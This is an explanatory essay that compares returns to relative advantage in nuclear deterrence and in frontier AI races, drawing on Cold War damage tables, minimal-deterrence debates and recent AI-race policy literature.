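# Does relative position matter more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons?

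## The two claims and how they can be compared

Relative position is how a state compares with its rivals, rather than how much it has in absolute terms. Nuclear strategists have argued for decades over how much it matters. One influential view is that it matters little, because a small nuclear force that can survive an attack protects its owner about as well as a large one, so a state loses very little by having a thousand fewer warheads than its rival. People now often claim the opposite about artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that AI can help build better AI and enlarge the economy that pays for it, so a lead should grow by itself and being behind should matter more each year.

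Showing that one claim is true does not settle whether the other is. The claims describe slightly different kinds of thing, and some of the disagreement about whether states must race in AI comes from confusing distinct quantities.

### Nuclear deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than it could hope to gain. A nuclear-armed state threatens to destroy an attacker's cities in order to prevent a nuclear strike or an invasion that would end the defending state. Before 1945 an army generally had to defeat the opposing army before it could do its worst to the enemy's population. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons were new because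 they can reach an enemy's population without first defeating its military. Bernard Brodie, another American strategist, drew the practical conclusion in 1946. He wrote that the military establishment had so far existed chiefly to win wars, and "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point).

The threat works only if the weapons survive to carry it out. An attacker might try to destroy them in a first strike. Strategists call attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, counterforce. A state that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate has a second-strike capability. States secure this capability by putting warheads where an enemy cannot easily find or hit them, such as on submarines, launchers that move by road, and bombers that can stay in the air.

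Minimal deterrence (also minimum or finite deterrence) is the policy of keeping only enough survivable weapons to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker. China long followed it, and India professes a version of it. The United States has gone well beyond it, with a force that can strike many targets in several countries, including their nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority means having more or better nuclear weapons than an opponent that also has them, and the United States initially tried to keep it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that Washington spent the 1940s and 1950s enlarging its stockpile to lock in an advantage. In the early 1960s, as the advantage shrank, it moved to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side could win a nuclear war and neither should therefore start one. This account compresses events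 somewhat. The Soviet Union still had far fewer warheads than the United States in the early 1960s, but the Americans were no longer confident that they could escape retaliation.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little numbers may matter. South Korea has more than twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China about 50 times as many. North Korea is also very poor, and it has thousands fewer warheads than the United States. He still judges it "quite secure against invasion", provided that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Before nuclear weapons, a state of that size would have needed a great power as an ally. Fearon notes that North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, so some of its safety may come from that.

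### Leading in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. These are large models, programs that acquire their abilities through training on very large amounts of data. Writers on regulation sometimes use the term more narrowly, for models capable enough to pose a severe risk to public safety, as Hatz (2025) does in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. A state can lead in model quality, in compute (the computing power used to train and run models), or in researchers who know how to improve models, and it may well lead in one while trailing in another.

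Leading in AI models is different from leading in compute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect national power to depend both on how capable a state's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them, because a large number of AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce. If so, a state with a slightly worse model and ten times the chips might come out ahead. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a state might also gain its advantage by spreading AI through its economy, without having been first to develop it. The leaders in development are mostly companies, so saying that a country leads usually means that firms under its jurisdiction do.

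Much of the literature is less about present systems than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs most cognitive tasks as well as capable humans, and superintelligence, which would far surpass humans. Nobody can be sure how outsiders would learn that a rival had built either one. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test within weeks, and even then some senior officials in Washington resisted the conclusion that a bomb had been tested. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the first superintelligence will probably leave no such trace. It is much harder for a state to judge how far behind it is in AI than to estimate how many missiles a rival has, so governments may have to act on a poor estimate.

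### The two claims as curves

The nuclear claim can be drawn as a curve of a state's security, meaning its safety from attack and conquest, against the number of its own survivable warheads. The curve rises steeply from zero, because the prospect of any retaliation greatly changes an attacker's decision. It then flattens as each further warhead adds less security, until more add almost nothing, a pattern economists call saturating returns. Where the flattening begins depends on how much damage a given number of warheads does and how much an attacker will bear.

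The AI claim is that the more capability a state has, the faster its capability grows. If *C* is capability, then d*C*/d*t* = *f*(*C*), where *f* rises with *C*. Returns compound because the state reinvests its gains, which speeds up further gains. If d*C*/d*t* is proportional to *C*, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the last. If it rises more than proportionally, growth is superexponential and each doubling takes less time than the last. If it rises less than proportionally, capability still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year.

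Several loops might produce such a curve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes self-reinforcing cycles in AI software, chip quality and chip manufacturing capacity, with better AI also attracting more investment. The loop that gets the most attention is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Nuclear weapons have no comparable loop, because a warhead in a silo does not help anyone design or pay for the next one.

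The nuclear curve shows how the benefit of an arsenal changes with its size, while the AI curve shows how capability grows over time. Both could be right. AI capability might compound for decades while the security it brings levels off early, much as the superpowers, if the saturation claim is correct, kept building warheads long after more warheads had stopped making them safer. A direct comparison would need a curve showing how a country's security depends on its own AI capability and its rival's. Most of the dispute is over the shape of that curve, and no war or crisis has yet provided the data to draw it.

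### Levels and leads

Returns to a level are benefits a state gets from how much it has, whatever its rivals have. For example, a vaccine designed with the help of AI protects a population just as well if another country had its own a year earlier. Returns to a lead are benefits a state gets only from having more than somebody else. Katzke and Futerman write that "Advantage is necessarily relative", and military advantage is almost by definition a return to a lead.

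The nuclear claim is that safety from conquest depends on the absolute size of a state's arsenal. But what counts is the number of *survivable* warheads, which depends partly on the other side. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and its enemy could destroy 90 percent of them in a first strike, leaving 20. If the enemy improves its sensors and missiles until it could destroy 99 percent, only two of the same 200 would survive. China is modernising its forces partly because of such worries about American reconnaissance, precision weapons and missile defence. Relative position can therefore matter a great deal on the nuclear side even if the ratio of warheads matters little.

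In AI the two kinds of return are mixed, and writers disagree about the proportions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) takes an extreme position. It gives the state that comes second a share *S* of the value of AGI and sets *S* at about zero, so nearly all the return comes from the lead. If *S* were one half, the two states would divide the value equally and coming first would bring no advantage. Tan supports the near-zero figure by pointing to what a superintelligent system could do for its owner in research and war, but the figure is an assumption of the model, so the model cannot be evidence for it.

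### Gaps and ratios

Compounding growth does not necessarily make a leader pull away in relative terms. Suppose two states start with capabilities *A*₀ and *B*₀ and both grow exponentially at the same rate *g*. After time *t* they have *A*₀e^(*gt*) and *B*₀e^(*gt*). The absolute gap between them, (*A*₀ − *B*₀)e^(*gt*), grows without limit, but the ratio stays at *A*₀/*B*₀.

If a leader starts at 2 and a follower at 1, and each doubles every year, after five years they stand at 64 and 32. The gap has grown from 1 to 32, but the leader is still twice as capable and the follower is still a year behind. Compounding alone does not widen a relative lead; the leader also has to grow at a faster rate than the follower. Superexponential growth could cause this, because growth rates would rise with capability and the leader's would always be higher. An advantage that the leader keeps to itself, such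 as the best chips, could also cause it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others through sale, copying, publication, hiring or theft, tends to narrow the lead.

The example also separates two measures of the gap. The time lead is how many months the follower is behind, and the capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader is. The relation between them depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every year, a twelve-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the follower. If it doubled every four months, the same lead would make the leader eight times as capable. So if progress sped up, a state could stay the same number of months behind and still fall much further behind in capability.

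Which measure matters depends on the contest. When two forces meet in battle, something like the ratio of their capabilities is relevant. When the prize is a particular capability, such as locating missile submarines, the relevant measure is how long the leader has it before the other side copies or counters it. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that decisive leads of this kind would probably be fleeting. Ratios are awkward in any case because capability has no natural unit, and a score of 80 on a test does not show twice the ability of a score of 40. A lead measured in months is cruder but easier to establish, by checking when the follower matched what the leader could do earlier.

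### Safety and capability

The vertical axes differ too. The nuclear curve's axis measures safety from conquest, while the AI curve's axis measures general capability and the wealth that comes with it. North Korea is very poor but, on Fearon's account, hard to invade, and a rich, inventive state could be vulnerable to attack. We therefore can't infer from the flattening of the nuclear curve whether a country in second place in AI would lose income, markets or influence.

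Before nuclear weapons, the two quantities were closely tied because a state's wealth and population largely fixed the size of the army it could raise. Fearon compares a severe conflict between great powers then to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. Between nuclear powers, the conflict becomes more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. Extra wealth is of limited use in such an auction, but it would regain its old importance if a state could use it to end its vulnerability to nuclear attack.

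Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Under subnuclear dominance, a state with superior AI could subdue adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A strategic monopoly would upset the nuclear balance itself and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. This is close to what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Katzke and Futerman write that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to make a credible threat of retaliation.

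### Who draws the contrast, and why

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually do so to argue for or against a policy. Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, so the fear of a rival getting there first does not justify panic, headlong racing or preventive attack. Tan argues that the prospect of shared catastrophe will not restrain states racing to AGI, because a state that waits loses nearly everything, whereas a state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives. Tan suggests that liability and prize-sharing might restrain them instead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, perhaps giving the first mover an advantage lasting years. They therefore argue for a regime in which states deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing because it adds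 the danger of losing human control over AI to the familiar dangers of being overtaken or provoking war.

Fearon and Tan could agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about the race. Tan assumes recursive self-improvement and superexponential growth when he motivates his model, but the model itself has a constant expected growth rate, and he says that his main results do not depend on the path of growth. They depend on the assumption that a catastrophe would strike leader and follower alike, so its harm cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Tan separately assumes that the follower gets a near-zero share, which makes the prize for coming first as large as it can be. Fearon's account of nuclear weapons casts doubt on that assumption, at least for states that have them.

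Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI. She reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an "arms race", mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon system, though they allow that there may be an arms race in its military applications. The support she cites for this agreement is fairly thin, chiefly a 2019 article by Maas, and the review covers only English-language works by writers who already thought the analogy worth pursuing. Still, the underlying point is hard to dispute. One can count warheads and ask what the last hundred added, but there is no similar count for a technology that is used in medicine, software, logistics and weapons at once, and whose benefits depend on how well a country uses it.

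Hatz finds that authors use the nuclear analogy for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike, and she does not conclude that it is useless. They draw on it for concepts such as deterrence and stability, for cautionary cases, and as a precedent for proposals that would otherwise sound too radical to discuss. Some of the work she reviews combines it with other analogies. For example, a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which each side must balance its power against the risk of catastrophe, with the first-mover advantages and uncertainty of a patent race. In that model, competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, which counts against the expectation that parity would calm an AI race, as many hoped it would calm the nuclear one.

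## Why a small nuclear force can be enough

The case for a small nuclear force starts from the fact that a country has only a few very large cities. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible aims at those first, so each later warhead hits a smaller place than the one before. In the 1960s the US Defense Department calculated how this would affect a retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union.

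### The damage curve

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, needed a rule for when to stop buying missiles. His department estimated how many Soviet citizens would die, and how much Soviet industry would be destroyed, if a given number of American warheads reached their targets. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reprints the table he used. The table counts one-megaton warheads, each with the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and assumes that Soviet citizens had little shelter from fallout. The last column below shows the added deaths divided by the added warheads.

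| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

Going from 100 warheads to 200 destroys another 15 percent of Soviet industry. Doubling again to 400 adds 9 points, and the doublings to 800 and 1,600 add 3 points each. Damage to industry therefore saturates after about 400 warheads, because there is very little left that another warhead could reach.

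The percentage of the population killed, by contrast, rises by 8, 9, 11 and 10 points over the same four doublings, with no slowdown. But each doubling takes twice as many warheads as the last, so the deaths per added warhead keep falling, from 250,000 to fewer than 25,000. Over this range the percentage killed is close to 11 + 9.5 log₂(*N*/100), where *N* is the number of warheads delivered. This curve has diminishing returns everywhere but never goes flat.

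McNamara's explanation was that American planners would have to attack "smaller and smaller cities, each requiring one delivered warhead". Beyond about 850 warheads, he said, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. His analysts marked a "knee" in the curve at 400 megatons, beyond which more seemed hardly worth the money. The knee is real for industry, but for deaths it is partly an effect of plotting warheads on a linear scale, since a logarithmic curve drawn that way always seems to bend somewhere.

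Other versions of the calculation use different numbers but also find diminishing returns. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, published theirs in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, they estimated that 100 delivered megatons would kill 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred megatons would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. Beyond that, they judged that returns would diminish sharply relative to the expense.

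Damage to industry levels off early because much of that industry was concentrated in a few places. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that is available on Atomic Archive, examined an extreme case, an attack on Soviet oil refineries alone. In its scenario, an attack limited to ten missiles or bombers destroyed 73 percent of the country's refining capacity.

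The shape of the curve depends on the country, though. McKinzie and colleagues also reprint McNamara's estimates for a Soviet attack on the United States with much larger, ten-megaton warheads. In those estimates, 100, 200, 400 and 800 warheads destroy 39, 50, 61 and 71 percent of industry. Each doubling adds 10 or 11 percentage points, with no clear knee in the curve, presumably because American industry was more spread out.

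The size of a warhead has diminishing returns too. The area a blast destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a one-megaton weapon destroys only about 4.6 times the area of a 100-kiloton weapon, despite having ten times the yield. This is why planners count in "equivalent megatons", and why ten small warheads do more damage to cities than one warhead of the same total yield.

All these figures are uncertain. McKinzie and colleagues modelled an attack on Russian cities with 150 warheads of 300 kilotons. They estimated 9 million deaths if everyone was inside reinforced concrete buildings and only blast damage counted, and 56 million if the explosions set off mass fires. These assumptions change the estimate sixfold, far more than any doubling of the arsenal does in McNamara's table. Even the lower estimate is a death toll on the scale of a world war, caused by about 2 percent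 of the strategic warheads the United States then had.

### From damage to safety

To judge how much safety a given number of expected deaths provides, we need some account of how an attacker decides. Suppose a government would gain *V* from a successful attack, and thinks that its victim will retaliate with probability *q*, doing damage *D*(*n*) with *n* delivered warheads. Attacking is a bad bet whenever *q* × *D*(*n*) is larger than *V*. Once *n* is big enough to make that true, extra warheads increase the damage without changing the decision. For example, a leader who would never accept losing 28 percent of his population does not become more cautious on hearing that the figure could be 49 percent. Safety can therefore level off while the death toll is still climbing, which is the step that supporters of minimal deterrence care about.

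Bernard Brodie had reached this conclusion by 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. In *The Absolute Weapon* he argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck the other side's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, later argued that relative position matters for conventional forces because the value of a tank or an aircraft depends on what it meets in battle. He thought it pointless to compare two nuclear forces that could both survive an attack and retaliate, because neither has to beat the other to deter an attack. In a 1979 article titled "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter", Robert Jervis argued against American strategists who feared the Soviet build-up. He held that the side with more warheads still could not protect its own people, so having more gave it no good reason to be bolder.

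McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, set the threshold much lower than McNamara's planners did. In a 1969 article he wrote that a decision that brought a single hydrogen bomb down on one of a country's own cities would be "a catastrophic blunder", and ten bombs on ten cities "a disaster beyond history". He and the others were judging how political leaders weigh such losses. Their judgement is plausible, but they did not prove it, and the damage table cannot confirm it.

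James Forsyth, Chance Saltzman and Gary Schaub, who taught at or worked for the US Air Force, set out the argument's assumptions in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (2010). They assume that every state wants to survive, that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, and that large arsenals give leaders little extra benefit because returns diminish quickly. The argument depends most on the third assumption, which they say means that statesmen are not sensitive to the actual number of weapons a rival has.

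Their evidence is the alarm in Washington whenever a state such as North Korea or Iran moves towards a bomb. They argue that if a handful of weapons in hostile hands can constrain the United States, nobody needs thousands. The alarm is good evidence that the first few weapons matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that the rest are unnecessary, since a government frightened by ten weapons could still be somewhat more frightened by a thousand.

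### How many are enough

Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub proposed that the United States keep 311 weapons, a number they reached by adding up launchers rather than by calculating damage. They wanted to keep all three parts of the existing American force so that an enemy would face three different problems at once. Their force had 100 land-based missiles, 192 missiles on eight submarines and 19 bombers, with one weapon for each missile and bomber. They wrote that if a surprise attack destroyed half of this force, the United States could still strike back more than 150 times.

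They expected four of the eight submarines in their plan to be in port at any time. If an attacker destroyed those four, every land-based missile and every bomber, the four submarines at sea would have 96 missiles, under a third of the force. Even so, the argument holds up fairly well on population figures. McKinzie and colleagues calculated how many 475-kiloton warheads would threaten a quarter of a country's people. The answer was 51 for Russia, 124 for the United States, 368 for China, 25 for France and 4 for North Korea. These are low estimates of what a planner would need, because they count everyone within nine kilometres of each explosion as threatened.

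McNamara's standard for "assured destruction" was roughly a quarter of the Soviet population, but the figures varied. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), the standard fell from 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry to 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. Payne (2023), in *Deterrence Via Intentional Civilian Targeting*, quotes another version, with 30 percent of the population, half of industry and 150 cities. Enthoven and Smith described the final figure as a judgement by the Secretary that the President, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Nobody had asked, or could have asked, the Soviet leaders what losses would make them give up.

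The standard also did not determine how many missiles the United States bought. Bundy recalled that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number "acceptably large", while the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, McNamara said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, if delivered, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. (His table has 28 percent of the population and 74 percent of industry for the same 400.) By his own account, he had more than five times as many weapons on alert as he needed. Around the same time, in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he recommended keeping Minuteman at 1,000 missiles while fitting 400 of them with several warheads each.

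Other proposals for a sufficient force vary widely. In 1961 the strategist Glenn Snyder guessed that the prospect of losing about ten cities would probably deter the Soviet Union, though he added that no one knew. In 2007 the physicist Sidney Drell and the diplomat James Goodby recommended a responsive force of 400 to 500 warheads, aimed at the power grid, transport and industry. McKinzie and colleagues wanted a few hundred. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub say that in theory two would be enough, one that the enemy might destroy and one that it knows it cannot. These writers are guessing differently about what an opponent would find unbearable, and some allow more than others for weapons that never arrive. The physics of the explosions explains little of the variation.

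### Payne's objection

Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official and long-standing critic of minimal deterrence, argues mainly from uncertainty. In *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter*, Payne (2016) says that nobody knows precisely what it takes to deter a given opponent, that the answer varies with the leader and the circumstances, and that it could change quickly even if somebody found it. Since a mistake could mean nuclear war, he wants a margin of safety, with more weapons, of more kinds, than would be needed to threaten an opponent's cities.

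In terms of the simple model above, Payne argues that we know neither *V* nor how an opponent values *D*. Some leaders, he writes, have knowingly risked the destruction of their societies for goals they thought more important. During the Cold War the US government came to believe that Soviet leaders cared most about their political control and their armed forces. A threat to Soviet cities might then not have threatened what those leaders valued most. Brodie gives this argument some support in a 1959 passage that Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub quote for their own side. He says that one must measure a deterrent partly against the incentives to aggression it has to overcome, and those incentives differ from one opponent to another.

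But larger numbers may not be the right response to this uncertainty. On McNamara's table, moving from 400 delivered warheads to 800 raises Soviet deaths from 28 to 39 percent, and a leader undeterred by the first figure would probably not be deterred by the second. Payne's margin makes more sense if the extra warheads have different targets, such as command bunkers and missile silos. These are numerous and hardened, and each needs at least one warhead, so damage to them rises roughly in proportion to the number of warheads until every target is covered. In their model, McKinzie and colleagues needed about 1,300 warheads to destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces, compared with 150 to 192 for their attacks on its cities. A state that aims to destroy its rival's weapons needs more warheads as the rival's arsenal grows, so the saturation argument no longer applies to it.

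Payne also objects that a plan to destroy cities is useless once deterrence has failed. If Russia or China attacked a few American targets, an American strike on their cities would invite the destruction of America's own. McNamara made much the same point in 1962, when he called the use of such a force against a major nuclear power's cities "tantamount to suicide". The problem is worse for allies. The United States promises to protect more than 30 countries, and a rival may doubt that it would invite attacks on New York to avenge one of them. In the model this means a low *q*, the probability of retaliation, and aiming more warheads at cities would not raise it. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub reply that alliances are often more trouble than they are worth. In effect, they concede that their case for 311 is much stronger for protecting the United States than for protecting its allies.

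Payne admits that his own approach involves speculation too, but defends it as the more prudent of the two. He also points out that every American administration for fifty years has rejected the minimalist standard. That shows what governments were comfortable with, and Bundy's story about the 1,000 missiles suggests that this depended partly on what Congress was comfortable with. Payne's argument does show that "enough" is a guess with a wide margin of error, but it gives much less reason to think that a state that only wants to avoid attack on itself needs thousands of weapons.

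### Only warheads that arrive count

Every figure so far has been for delivered warheads, the ones that reach their targets and explode. A state owns more than it can deliver, because some will be destroyed on the ground and others will fail or be shot down. As a formula:

delivered = arsenal × share that survives × share that works and gets through

If a state has 200 warheads, a quarter would survive a first strike, and 80 percent of those would work and get through, then 200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 would arrive. If the rival then builds better sensors and more accurate missiles, and the surviving share falls to 5 percent, only 200 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 8 would arrive. The state would have lost four-fifths of its deterrent while keeping the same number of warheads, and it would need 1,000 warheads to get back to 40.

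The rival's strength therefore affects the arsenal a country needs through the survival term. Defences affect it through the last term, since a missile shield that stops half the incoming warheads doubles the arsenal its opponent needs. Shelters have a smaller effect. In McNamara's table, a nationwide Soviet shelter programme would have cut the deaths from 400 warheads from 28 percent of the population to 21 percent. Going by the other rows, the United States would then have needed roughly 650 warheads to kill 28 percent.

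How much the fall from 40 warheads to 8 matters depends on whose threshold is right. McKinzie and colleagues estimate that 40 warheads of 475 kilotons could threaten a quarter of the people of Britain, France or Germany, and would come fairly close for Russia. Eight could do so only for a few small countries such as North Korea or Syria. If McNamara's planners were right, the state has lost its deterrent against any great power, and a good but imperfect first strike would be enough. If Bundy is right, the state has hardly lost anything, since eight hydrogen bombs on eight cities is still very near his disaster beyond history. A small force would then be very hard to neutralise, because the rival would have to destroy more than 99.3 percent of the 200 warheads to bring the expected number of arrivals below one.

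An average of eight also does not show how much the number of arriving warheads could vary. If each of the 200 warheads had an independent 4 percent chance of arriving, the chance that none arrived would be about 1 in 3,500. But their chances are not independent, because a submarine carries dozens of warheads and the enemy either has found it or has not. An average of eight could mean that about eight nearly always get through, or that 160 get through once in twenty attempts and none otherwise. The difference would matter greatly to an attacker confident of having found every submarine, and to the defender, who has to make sure that no single discovery could expose the whole force.

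### Britain, India and China before its build-up

Britain's experience shows how missile defences can weaken a small nuclear force. For much of the Cold War, British planners followed what became known as the Moscow criterion, which held that Britain alone should be able to destroy the Soviet capital. They chose Moscow because its destruction was the one loss they were confident no Soviet leader would accept. This required very few warheads, but Moscow was also the only Soviet city with a system for shooting down missiles. In the 1970s Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade that gave its submarine missiles decoys to confuse the defences. To make room for them, Britain cut the warheads on each missile from three to two. The government believed this gave Britain a better deterrent, even with fewer warheads. A 1978 review, the Duff-Mason report, also considered a criterion of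 severe damage to Leningrad and about nine other cities, which would have avoided Moscow's defences.

Britain's deterrent also depends heavily on its weapons surviving a first strike. Since 1969, Britain has normally kept one missile submarine on patrol at a time, so after a surprise attack it could count only on the weapons on board. An enemy that could reliably track that submarine would be able to destroy nearly all of Britain's nuclear force.

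India has refused to say how many warheads it needs. Its official doctrine, published in January 2003, commits it to a "credible minimum deterrent", to no first use of nuclear weapons, and to retaliation that would inflict unacceptable damage. Jaswant Singh, then foreign minister, had explained in 1999 that the minimum was not a fixed quantity. The refusal is probably evasive to some extent, but it also follows from the doctrine. India has to adjust the size of its arsenal as the missiles and sensors of its two nuclear-armed neighbours change if it wants the same number of warheads to reach their targets.

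China went furthest in relying on a small force. For decades after its first test in 1964, it kept only a few weapons, and those were vulnerable. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, in "China's Search for Assured Retaliation" (2010), trace this mainly to the beliefs of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who thought that nuclear weapons served to prevent nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail and that a small number was enough. They also say that political turmoil and weak military planning delayed any more elaborate strategy. Later leaders held on to the idea of a small force but worked harder to make it survivable, with road-mobile missiles and submarines.

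In 2001, according to McKinzie and colleagues, fewer than two dozen Chinese missiles could reach the United States, and each carried one warhead. If a quarter survived and 80 percent of those got through, four or five warheads would arrive, while McNamara's standard would have required 124. China was relying on something much closer to Bundy's threshold. Nobody attacked it, but that could be because its small force was enough to deter an attack or because nobody wanted to attack. McKinzie and colleagues predicted that an American missile defence would lead China to build more, and that India and then Pakistan might follow. China still had only a few hundred warheads in about 2020, before its recent rapid build-up.

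### Accuracy and sensors

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that the surviving share is falling. States have mainly protected their missiles by putting them in reinforced concrete silos and by hiding them. Lieber and Press think that greater accuracy has weakened the protection silos give, and that better sensors are making missiles harder to hide.

They calculate that, as accuracy improved, the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a strongly hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 80 percent in 2017. For American land-based missiles, it rose from 54 to 74 percent. Suppose an attacker sends two submarine warheads at each of 200 silos, and each shot succeeds or fails independently. About 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate, but only 8 at the 2017 rate. Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads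 that explode high enough to create little fallout, so a strike would kill far fewer civilians. McKinzie and colleagues had estimated that an attack aimed only at nuclear forces would kill 8 to 12 million Russians, and a toll of that size is itself a reason for an attacker to hold back.

The evidence on hiding is more mixed. Lieber and Press describe satellites, drones and undersea listening systems that detect more kinds of signal, watch for longer at a time and report what they find faster. They think this trend favours the searcher, and better software for sorting the data, including AI, would help too. But the crews of truck-mounted launchers can hide in tunnels, use decoys or move more often, and an attacker has to find almost every launcher within the same short period. Finding nine launchers in ten would be a great success in a conventional war, but it would leave a tenth of a nuclear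 force able to retaliate.

Lieber and Press conclude that states should be wary of deep cuts in their arsenals, the opposite of what McKinzie and colleagues recommended. Their worry makes sense because the share of a force that survives an attack depends on how many silos the defender has. An attacker with 400 accurate warheads can send two at each of 200 silos and leave 8 intact. If the defender has 400 silos, the attacker can send only one at each, and 80 survive. Doubling the force multiplies the survivors by ten, although each survivor could do only as much damage to a city as before. At the accuracy of 1985, the same doubling would have raised the survivors from about 166 to 364. Adding silos would then have made almost no difference to a defender with 200, because even that force left far more survivors than any advocate of minimal deterrence was asking for.

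## What larger nuclear arsenals have and have not bought

If returns level off as early as advocates of minimal deterrence believe, a state with several times its rival's warheads should gain little from the extra ones. The record since 1945 allows a partial test, with four years in which only one country had the bomb, four decades of superpower competition, and a few dozen crises between nuclear-armed states. The record is a poor test of deterrence because nobody can say which attacks would have happened without the weapons. Most research has therefore looked at compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent do something or give something up, where success and failure are easier to see.

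### Wrestling matches and auctions

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches and nuclear crises to auctions. The comparison depends on what the loser of a battle can still do. A state that still has its nuclear weapons can respond to a defeat by raising the danger of nuclear war or by using a few of those weapons. The stronger side then has to decide whether the prize is worth the added danger.

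A simple model shows what decides the auction. Suppose a state gains *V* if it prevails, gets nothing if it backs down, and loses *D* if the crisis ends in nuclear war. If the probability of war from standing firm is *p*, standing firm is worthwhile as long as (1 − *p*)*V* is larger than *pD*. The highest risk the state will accept is therefore

*p*\* = *V* / (*V* + *D*)

A state with *V* = 10 and *D* = 90 will accept a risk of up to 10 percent. If it cares three times as much, so that *V* = 30, it will accept up to 25 percent. If it instead halves the damage it would suffer, so that *V* = 10 and *D* = 45, it will accept about 18 percent. In this example, a state that has halved its own losses would still accept less risk than an unprotected rival that cares three times as much.

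Fearon's extreme example is North Korea. An American invasion would probably end Kim Jong Un's rule and perhaps his life, so for him nuclear war would be hardly worse than giving in. *D* is then close to zero and *p*\* is close to 1. The United States would like to see the regime gone but can live with it, and an invasion might lead to the destruction of Los Angeles, so its *p*\* is tiny. Thousands of additional American warheads do not change either value much, as long as some of Kim's would survive a first strike.

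Fearon adds that the American advantage has not noticeably helped Washington make North Korea stop building nuclear weapons or change its other behaviour. The auction also works against Kim, because South Korea and the United States care far more about keeping Seoul than he could plausibly care about taking it. His weapons have not won him any territory. Nuclear weapons seem to favour whichever side has the more vital interest, which is usually the side defending what it already holds.

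Fearon still considers war between nuclear powers possible. The more both sides care about something, the higher each will bid, and he names Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as places where the danger has been or could be serious. A reputation for recklessness also helps a state in such an auction. Neither side knows how much the other values what is at stake (*V*), and each has reasons to exaggerate its own *V*.

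### Kroenig against Sechser and Fuhrmann

A larger arsenal can still be an advantage in the auction model. A state with more warheads may be able to destroy some of its rival's before they are launched, which lowers its own *D*. It can also do more damage to the rival, which raises the rival's *D*. Earlier writers had treated arsenal size and willingness to run risks as rival explanations of who wins a crisis. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) used these effects to argue that arsenal size affects willingness to run risks, because the side that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to take greater risks.

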